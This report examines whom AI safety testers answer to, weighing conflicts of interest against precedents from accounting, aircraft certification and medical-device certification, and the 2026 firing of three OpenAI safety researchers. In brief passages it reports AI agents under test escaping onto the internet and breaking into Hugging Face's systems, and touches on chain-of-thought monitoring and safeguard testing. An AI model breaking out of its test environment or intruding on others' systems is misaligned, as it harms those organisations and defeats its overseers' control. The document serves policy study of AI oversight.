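# Whom AI safety testers answer to when developers, regulators or the public employ them

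## Testers, principals and conflicts of interest

AI safety testers examine AI systems, and the companies that build them, for danger. They try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it lies or does things nobody asked for, and whether its developer would notice if it did. Few people do this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes have a few hundred dedicated staff.

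In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, got out onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. The chief executives of both companies then promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms. At the end of September, executives of six companies signed a White House document containing a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Independence is hard to achieve because every tester depends on somebody for wages, access to the model or permission to publish, and that person or organisation may hope for a particular result.

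### What testers do, and in what position

In a capability test, the tester gives the model questions or tasks, in biology or hacking for instance, and scores its responses. In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get round the developer's protections, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. A tester can also review the company itself, for example by checking whether anyone reads the alerts when an AI agent misbehaves, or what the incident reports contain. Developers' own teams usually assess capabilities first and protections second, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, and outsiders can add to either stage. The results feed into decisions about whether to add protections, postpone a release or go ahead, as evaluators explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

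AI safety testers hold five kinds of position. Some are employees of the developer. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged in-house evaluation more mature than external evaluation and said it had better access to the relevant material, but warned that firms may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

Others are outsiders invited in by the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluators whom a company only lets in from those it commissions and pays, and notes that the company controls the terms in both cases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outsiders with greater access, who can use a developer's internal systems, staff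 and documents much as an employee would, typically from a desk in its offices.

Civil servants test models too, notably at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Legally required auditors barely exist yet. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state certify verification organisations but, as Kalkar and colleagues note, does not require developers to use one. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent external evaluators test their models. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), what independence those evaluators should have.

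Other researchers have no contract and test whatever a company offers to the public. No client can dismiss them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that they still risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied the problems that arise when one party acts for another. They call the party who wants the work done, and to whom the worker answers, the principal. The agent does the work and knows more about it. (An agent in this sense is a person or a firm; software that acts on its own is an "AI agent".) When a house buyer hires a surveyor, the buyer is the principal and the surveyor is the agent. The buyer hires the surveyor because he can't judge the condition of a roof himself, and for the same reason he can't judge whether the surveyor inspected it properly.

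Hidden information is part of the problem. Evaluators read the transcripts of a test, but the public sees only the report. Brundage and colleagues remark that outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. In AI testing, evaluators also lack information themselves, because the developer knows far more about its model than they do and can choose what to show them.

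It is even harder to detect how much effort a tester made. A report can truthfully state that the tester found no dangerous capability even if the model is dangerous and the tester stopped too early to discover it. Sometimes the tester has little say over how long the testing lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before its release. It got four, NPR reported, although under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, which readers could hardly have guessed otherwise.

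Principals usually protect themselves by watching the agent, tying pay to results or punishing failure. Tying pay to results works badly here because it gives testers a reason to report whatever is rewarded, whether clean results or alarms. Watching a tester requires someone who understands the work equally well, such as a second tester who repeats a sample of the tests to check whether the original results were honest and competent. This back-check costs money, and the second tester also needs access to the system.

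Safety testers generally have several principals, who want different things. The developer wants to release on schedule and keep its trade secrets. A regulator wants to know whether the company has obeyed the rules. The public wants to be warned of any danger. Economists call this arrangement common agency and expect it to cause particular problems. Each principal may try to win the agent over for its own ends or leave the monitoring to the others, and the agent may play one principal off against another. The public is likely to leave the monitoring to others because it has many members, most of whom could not interpret a test result even if they had one.

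The interests of a tester's principals can conflict over a single paragraph of a report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person who knew of past dealings with the developers said that information the developers treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Two other people told the agency that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Even if both companies are right, the overlap remains, and an evaluator deciding whether to publish such a paragraph must choose which principal to serve.

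### Five questions about any tester

"Whom does this tester work for?" is therefore too coarse a question. It helps to split it into five, each about a different power:

1. Who appoints the tester? Whoever chooses can choose someone agreeable, and can choose someone else next time.
2. Who pays?
3. Who grants access? Whoever holds the model decides which version the tester sees, for how long, and whether the protections are on or off.
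4. Who controls publication? This covers editorial control, meaning the power to decide what a report contains or whether it appears at all, and redaction, the removal of particular information beforehand.
5. Who can punish or dismiss the tester? Punishment may be the sack or a lawsuit, or just a closed account.

Control over a tester often rests mostly with one party, but it can also be divided. Kalkar and colleagues find that developers largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read. By contrast, a nonprofit that tests a model by invitation depends on both the developer and its own donors. The developer chooses the nonprofit and gives it access to the model, while charitable donors pay its staff. The nonprofit writes its own report, under a contract that may bar it from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.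 The donors can punish it by ending their grants, and the developer can punish it by not inviting it back. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a real case from November 2026, in which OpenAI chose the evaluator Apollo Research and controls its access. Apollo publishes the reports, and OpenAI may request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unflattering.

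A legal mandate doesn't settle all five either. The Illinois statute makes the audit compulsory, but the company being audited still hires the auditor. Charnock and colleagues quote the statute's wording, under which the developer must "annually retain a third party".

A government salary does not guarantee that a tester is independent either. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, staff of Kenya's AI safety institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were listed as co-authors on the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects they also studied, testers who had authority over a test's design but did not control the computers, data and model access it needed were at most partly independent. The sample is small and rests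 on public documents, but it is good evidence that having a say in one part of a test does not give testers a say in the rest.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants faced conflicts of interest long before AI testers did. The international code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. This hypothetical third party need not be an accountant, but must know enough to weigh the facts impartially.

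A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias a professional's judgement, whether or not it does, so pointing one out does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer may still write a scrupulous report, and one with no visible ties may hold back criticism out of fear. Rules mostly deal with ties because nobody can inspect a state of mind.

IESBA sorts the things that endanger independence into five threats. All five already have counterparts in AI testing.

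The most obvious conflict is self-interest, where a financial or other interest may sway the tester's judgement. Many experts in frontier AI hold shares in the companies that need auditing. Excluding them all might leave too few qualified people, so Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Many of these companies are private, so a former employee may struggle to sell shares at short notice.

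Self-review arises when testers must rely on their own earlier work, or that of colleagues in the same firm, and fail to judge it properly. A developer's employee is in this position when testing a safeguard that another team at the company designed. One organisation told the NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

Another threat is advocacy, where someone promotes a client's position so far that they lose their objectivity. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses and that the two companies run a joint business group. Nobody has shown that this relationship has influenced any finding, but a firm that helps sell a product and also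 judges its maker's safety has two jobs that conflict when it finds a problem. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, which adds a self-interest threat. The accountants' board expressly recognises that one circumstance may create several threats.

Familiarity biases testers more slowly, as long or close dealings make them too sympathetic to the people they assess. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes how embedded auditors get a badge and a desk and go to the Friday drinks, until the staff are "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which overseers gradually adopt the interests of those they oversee. But requiring distance can exclude qualified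 testers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

Under the accountants' definition, intimidation covers pressure, "actual or perceived", that deters someone from acting objectively. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, as reported in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Whichever account is right, the threat exists under this definition if the remaining staff believe that talking to evaluators could get them fired.

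### When silence pays

In an invented example of the self-interest threat, an evaluator's $2 million contract with a developer is up for renewal, and the evaluator has found something bad. The chance of renewal is 90% if its report is flattering and 50% if it reports the finding. Reporting the finding therefore costs the evaluator an expected $0.8 million, or 40% of $2 million.

Hiding the finding has a cost too, if anyone discovers it. Say $5 million, counting lawsuits, lost clients and a ruined name. If the chance of discovery is *p*, silence has an expected cost of *p* × $5 million. On money alone, silence pays whenever

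*p* × 5 < 0.8, that is, whenever *p* < 0.16.

So an evaluator who thinks the chance of discovery is below 16% gains by keeping quiet. Most people have a conscience and would not weigh the choice this way, so the calculation measures the pressure on evaluators and does not predict what they will do. It also leaves out the harm to the public from the hidden danger, because the evaluator doesn't bear that harm.

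Changing the figures shows where reforms could help. Doubling the penalty to $10 million lowers the threshold to 8%, while doubling the value of the contract raises it to 32%. If someone other than the developer decides on renewal, regardless of how favorable the report is, the tester loses nothing by being honest and the threshold is zero. Back-checks don't change the threshold, but they raise the chance of discovery above it.

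In a worse variant, an evaluator who suspects a problem avoids looking hard for it, and so has no finding to hide. If the problem comes out later, it looks like bad luck or ordinary incompetence and might cost the evaluator $1 million rather than $5 million. That raises the threshold to 0.8 divided by 1, or 80%. This is another case of hidden effort, and on these figures it is a much safer form of dishonesty than hiding a finding.

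A nonprofit evaluator that lives on donations and charges the developer nothing can have the same conflict of interest. It depends on the developer for early access to unreleased models, which it needs for the research its donors support. Suppose it would give up $2 million of its budget to keep that access, and that an unflattering report cuts its chance of being invited back from 90% to 50%. These numbers are the same as in the case with a fee, so staying silent still benefits the evaluator below the 16% threshold.

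METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. It has nonetheless disclosed, according to NPR, that this free use and its work with nonpublic models give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Brundage and colleagues argue that separating payment from the result is not enough, because an auditor may still feel that future work or continued access depends on the result. They describe a pressure that assessors may face, and do not claim to have found anyone softening a report.

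In one respect, control over access gives a developer more influence over evaluators than payment does. An evaluator who loses a paying client can look for another, but only one company can grant access to a given unreleased model. Independent funding still helps, because a nonprofit with its own donors can refuse bad terms and still pay its staff. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into schemes in which insurers, regulators or an industry levy would pay auditors. Such a scheme would end auditors' dependence on the developer's fees, but they would still depend on the developer for access unless someone could compel it to grant that access.

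## Accountants, aircraft engineers and product certifiers

Lenders rely on audited accounts, passengers on an aircraft's certificate, and patients on the mark that lets a company sell an implant. They did not hire the checkers and usually never meet them. When the checking was careless, courts and legislatures have to decide what the checkers owed the people who relied on them. Accountants have argued about this for a century, and judges still quote the answer a New York court gave in 1931.

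### The lender who had not hired the auditor

Early in 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that relied on loans. The accountants knew that Stern would show the result to banks and other lenders. They supplied 32 certified copies of a balance sheet that put Stern's net worth at about $1.07 million, when the company was insolvent. The employee in charge of Stern's accounts had added $706,843 to the ledger by hand for sales that never happened. A junior accountant from Touche saw the new entry and included it in the total, assuming it would be checked later. A jury could find from the evidence that nobody ever checked it. A finance company called Ultramares required a certified balance sheet before it would lend to Stern. It got one, lent the money, and sued the accountants after Stern went bankrupt.

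Cardozo (1931), chief judge of New York's highest court, accepted in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* that a jury could fairly find the audit negligent, but still threw out the jury's award of $187,576. He held that the accountants owed care to Stern, the company they audited, because they had a contract with it, but owed lenders only honesty. If they owed care to every reader, Cardozo reasoned, one slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He also doubted that a businessman who receives a certificate without paying for it, as one of many possible investors, expects more than honesty.

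Much depended on how specific the intended reader was. In an earlier case, the same court had made public weighers compensate a buyer of beans for a wrong weight, although the seller had ordered the weighing. The weighers had made out a copy for that buyer, and informing him was the "end and aim of the transaction". Stern, by contrast, might show its balance sheet to anyone. By this reasoning, a tester owes least to the largest group of people who could suffer, which is an uncomfortable result if the product tested endangers the general public. But Ultramares had lost only money, and Cardozo noted that makers of physically dangerous goods could already owe care to strangers, so his decision does not settle how a court would treat a negligent safety test.

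Ultramares did win a new trial on its claim of fraud. The accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and people who certify a fact without knowing it to be true can be liable for fraud even if they believe it. They had sampled about 200 invoices, but did not claim that the sample included any of the 17 invoices behind the false entry. Cardozo wrote that sampling was probably good enough for routine entries, but not for an item with no support in the underlying books.

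This limits how far testers can protect themselves by choosing not to look for problems. A tester who writes "we examined the safeguards and they work" without examining them risks a fraud claim. Writing "we found no problem in the time we had" probably doesn't carry that risk, unless the work was so thin that the tester cannot have believed in it.

Cardozo thought a legislature should create any wider duty, and Congress created part of one two years later. The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of newly registered securities sue an accountant who certified false figures in the registration statement. The accountant's main defence is to prove a reasonable investigation. Outside such statutes, Cardozo's reasoning has lasted. The Berkman Klein Center's *B. Economic Harm*, a chapter of a torts casebook, includes a later decision under Massachusetts law in which the judges quoted his sentence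 and refused to make auditors liable to every foreseeable reader. They noted that the client supplies the information an auditor works from and then controls who sees the report.

### The public watchdog

In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court described the auditor's position in nearly opposite terms. Arthur Young audited the oil company Amerada Hess. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had found $7,830 of questionable payments by the company and opened a criminal investigation. It demanded the auditor's working papers on Amerada's possible tax bills, which would show where the company's tax positions were weakest. Amerada told Arthur Young to refuse. A lower court had protected the papers, fearing that companies would otherwise stop being frank with their auditors.

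The justices unanimously rejected that protection. They reasoned that a lawyer is the client's advocate, but an auditor who certifies public accounts assumes "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" and owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, shareholders and investors. They called this a "public watchdog" function. They also did not expect companies to withhold information from their auditors, because an auditor who cannot get the necessary information cannot give a clean opinion. The auditor must instead publish a qualified or adverse opinion, or decline to give one, which alerts investors.

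The decision was narrower than these phrases suggest. No investor was suing, and the decision gave investors no new right to damages. The IRS won because Congress had given it the power to summon documents, and the auditor's public role was a reason not to make an exception. POGO's *Accounting’s Big Lie*, a polemic from a group that monitors the US government, quotes the watchdog passage and objects that the audited companies are still the clients, and that auditors have "powerful motivation to keep their clients happy". Enron's collapse, seventeen years after the decision, made that objection hard to dismiss.

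### Enron and the law that followed

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy trader Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron had kept debts and losses out of its accounts through partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. A committee of Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, later found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on some of these deals. Andersen's auditors therefore faced a clear self-review threat, because they were judging arrangements on which their firm had advised.

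Enron brought in just over 0.5% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so the firm as a whole had a strong financial reason to protect its reputation. But David Duncan, the partner who led the audit from Houston, depended on Enron far more than the firm did. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. One of them recorded that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Enron could even influence disagreements within Andersen. In March, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

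In October 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began asking questions, and Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm over the shredding, not the quality of its audits. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the prosecution had left almost nothing of the firm.

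Before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, executives commonly hired the auditors who would check their figures. The Act requires the board's audit committee to appoint the auditor, set its pay and supervise its work, and bars committee members from taking consulting fees from the company. Auditors may no longer sell certain services to companies they audit, such as bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets or running the internal audit. They may still give tax advice if the committee approves it first. The partner in charge and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over after five years, though the firm can stay indefinitely. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.

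The Act also ended the profession's self-regulation of listed-company audits. A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits and review the working papers, as a kind of back-check, and the board can fine firms and bar individuals. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board, and no company can withhold its share because it dislikes a finding. The company under audit still pays the auditor's fee, an arrangement that researchers have since tested experimentally in another trade.

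An older duty concerns what auditors do when they come across something illegal. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and it works in stages:

1. An auditor who sees signs of an illegal act works out whether it probably happened and how it affects the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
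2. If the act is material to the accounts, and neither senior management nor the board has put it right, the auditor considers whether that failure would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report. If so, the auditor reports to the full board.
3. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC and to give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning does not remove this duty.

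The statute protects the auditor from private lawsuits over that report's contents and lets the SEC seek penalties from an auditor who wilfully fails to send it. So an auditor's duty of confidence to the client gives way only after a long series of steps, and auditors have seldom reached the last one. Companies may usually correct themselves in time, or auditors may usually find a reason to stop earlier, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

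### Boeing engineers who sign for the government

Auditors work for a different firm from the one they audit, but many of the people who certify Boeing's aircraft are Boeing employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, and US law allows it to delegate. When an engineer with delegated authority examines something such as a test report or a wiring design and finds that it meets the regulations, that finding counts as the FAA's. The engineer answers to the FAA when making such findings, but Boeing decides their pay and promotion and directs the rest of their work.

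Under an older system, the FAA appointed such engineers one by one and dealt with them directly. In 2009 it authorised Boeing to run a unit of them. Boeing selected the members, who reported to company managers, and those managers dealt with the FAA. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office of about 45.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Several official inquiries then looked at how Boeing's delegated engineers had worked.

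In October 2019, a review by aviation authorities from several countries reported signs of undue pressure on the delegated engineers. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, which had Boeing's internal documents, gave more detail in September 2020. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated engineers who answered had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey recorded impressions and cannot show that pressure changed any particular finding about MCAS. The committee's account of a 2012 simulator session is more troubling. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that four delegated engineers knew of this and that none of them told the FAA.

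Experts appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was basically effective, and recommended keeping delegation but improving it. That December, Congress also kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which left the engineers on Boeing's payroll but moved other powers to the FAA. The FAA now approves each engineer the company proposes and assigns advisers to stay in direct contact with them. Before delegating findings on critical design features, it must review the underlying assumptions about how pilots will react. A manager who harasses or threatens one of these engineers over a finding breaks the law and risks a civil penalty. The Act also legally protects manufacturers' employees from retaliation for reporting safety violations.

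Boeing had reorganised its unit to make interference harder. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Although Congress could forbid threats fairly easily, employers still set pay, and it is much harder to prove that a disappointing pay rise was a punishment.

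### The certifier and the patients

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. Before a company could sell such devices, EU law required a check by a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state designates. Manufacturers could choose which body to apply to. PIP chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. Late in 2002, PIP began filling implants with an unauthorised gel instead of the one described in its file.

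TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants, though it could have done both. The EU directive allowed surprise visits and obliged PIP to admit inspectors and give them all relevant information. TÜV Rheinland had a legal right of access, which AI evaluators mostly lack, but made little use of it. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency spent two days at PIP and found that the company had used a different gel in many implants. PIP went into liquidation within two weeks, which made the certifier the obvious party to sue.

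Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that the certifier's contract was with PIP, and that including patients in it would extend the certifier's liability indefinitely. Cardozo had made the same argument in a case about a bad loan.

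Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the judges held that the certifier's involvement is meant to protect patients, which the German appeal court had denied. They also held that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But it must be alert, and once there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Otherwise, its duty to suspend or withdraw an unjustified certificate would be "a dead letter". National law determines whether an injured patient can get damages from a careless certifier. The directive required certifiers to carry liability insurance, but the judges declined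 to infer from this that patients had a right to compensation.

Much then depended on what counts as evidence, a question French courts spent years on. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that ruling. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, annulled the reversal and sent the dispute to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which recounted this history.

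A parallel case with more than 8,500 parties led to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). PIP's purchases of the approved gel had fallen sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none but made about 20,000 implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department's accounts. TÜV Rheinland argued that comparing gel purchases with implant production was complicated. Auditors would have had to pick one gel out of a long list of raw materials and allow for old stock, which made sense only if they already suspected something. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. The judges still considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

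However, the higher court annulled part of the judgment against TÜV Rheinland. The lower court had held that the certifier's failings let PIP mark its implants as compliant from April 2001. But the fraud began only in late 2002, and the lower court itself found that the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. A certifier that overlooks a sign of fraud is not responsible for what happened before that sign appeared.

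In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland stressed that the rulings that day had quashed all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the dispute to Lyon. It added that criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, however, reported the same rulings as final confirmation that the certifier was liable. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because PIP deceived the auditors and the auditors also overlooked a figure that should have made them suspicious.

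In January 2026, almost sixteen years after the French inspectors found the gel, the Toulon court ordered final compensation for 371 women, 341 of them British. The women's lawyer put the amounts at €6,000 to €47,000 each and expected a series of similar decisions over the next two years, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

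### What outsiders could enforce

The five powers over a tester fell to different parties in each trade.

| | Auditor of a US listed company since 2002 | Boeing's delegated engineers before the 2020 law | TÜV Rheinland at PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The audit committee of the company's board | Boeing, under procedures the FAA approved | PIP |
| Who pays | The company under audit | Boeing | PIP |
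| Who grants access | The company, but an auditor it obstructs can refuse a clean opinion | Boeing | PIP, under a legal duty to admit inspectors |
| Who controls publication | The auditor writes the opinion and the company must file it | Nobody published the findings, which went to Boeing and the FAA | The inspection report went to PIP |
| Who can punish | The company by dismissal, the oversight board and the SEC by sanctions, investors by some lawsuits | Boeing as employer, the FAA by withdrawing authority | PIP by going elsewhere, the state by ending the designation, patients through national courts |

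In all three trades the tester had a stated duty to someone other than the paying client, but that duty alone did not determine what outsiders could do about a breach. Ultramares could sue the auditor for fraud but not for carelessness. The "ultimate allegiance" in *Arthur Young* gave investors no claim they could take to court, while Section 10A specifies what the auditor must do, by when, and which authority can penalise the auditor. Boeing's engineers owed the FAA honest findings, but Boeing controlled their careers. The EU check was meant to protect patients like PIP's, but they still needed a national court to award them compensation.

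AI auditors could easily repeat the mistake of treating a stated duty as an enforceable one. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that they need no new rules on independence because ISAE 3000, an international accounting standard for audits of things other than past finances, already provides such rules. The standard separates the party that commissions the work from the "intended users" who rely on it, and allows a regulator to commission the work. Brown, who writes for an AI audit firm, is right that nobody needs to reinvent this distinction. But Touche knew that lenders would use its certificate, and Ultramares, one of those lenders, still could not recover damages for negligence.

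Outsiders also have to prove what the tester did, though they did not see the work. In *Ultramares* the evidence included the accountants' own time sheets. The French judges relied on purchasing figures from a criminal investigation and on what TÜV Rheinland's auditors had told the investigators. The congressional committee had Boeing's survey. If the public had a right to careful work from AI evaluators, it would face the same difficulty, because it does not see the test transcripts.

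## Employees who test their own company's models

A developer's safety staff can read test transcripts that outsiders rarely see. They can also ask the engineers who trained a model why it behaved as it did, and get a fault fixed before outsiders hear of it. But the developer can dismiss them. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers on 1 October 2026, in a dispute that is largely about whom an in-house tester may talk to.

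### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment, meaning aims their developers did not intend. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let the nonprofit METR examine some internal records and made Korbak its technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to help read the logs.

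The two sides mostly agree on what happened next, as described in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

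OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that it had found a breach of trust beyond anything the three had mentioned in public, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that nobody at OpenAI had approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

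Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Neither man accepts the reason he was given. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote, as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that all three researchers lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

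Wang says OpenAI made a different complaint against her, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, says that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself, but it has not said publicly what it did object to.

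All three deny that they ever gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The public evidence is not enough to settle the matter. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. The text of those rules would help to settle the dispute, as would the Signal messages if they still existed. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they also erased evidence that could have cleared him or shown he was at fault. The blogger thezvi is sceptical of OpenAI in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* but accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep a personnel investigation's findings private.

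On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

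The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's other fear, that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Evaluators would have trouble noticing this, because frightened employees and employees with nothing to report both stay quiet.

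### Pay, shares and launch dates

A developer hires its in-house testers, pays them, decides what they may look at and publish, and can fire them. Boeing engineers who did work delegated by a regulator were in a similar position, but they at least made their findings on the regulator's behalf.

Managers exert most of this control through ordinary decisions about projects, promotion and pay rises. AI developers also pay staff much of their income in company shares, typically released over several years. A tester whose finding delays a launch may therefore reduce the value of her own shares, and if the company fires her, she normally loses those it has not yet released. If her unreleased shares are worth $1 million and she thinks a blunt report adds ten percentage points to her risk of dismissal, the report costs her an expected $100,000, before counting her salary.

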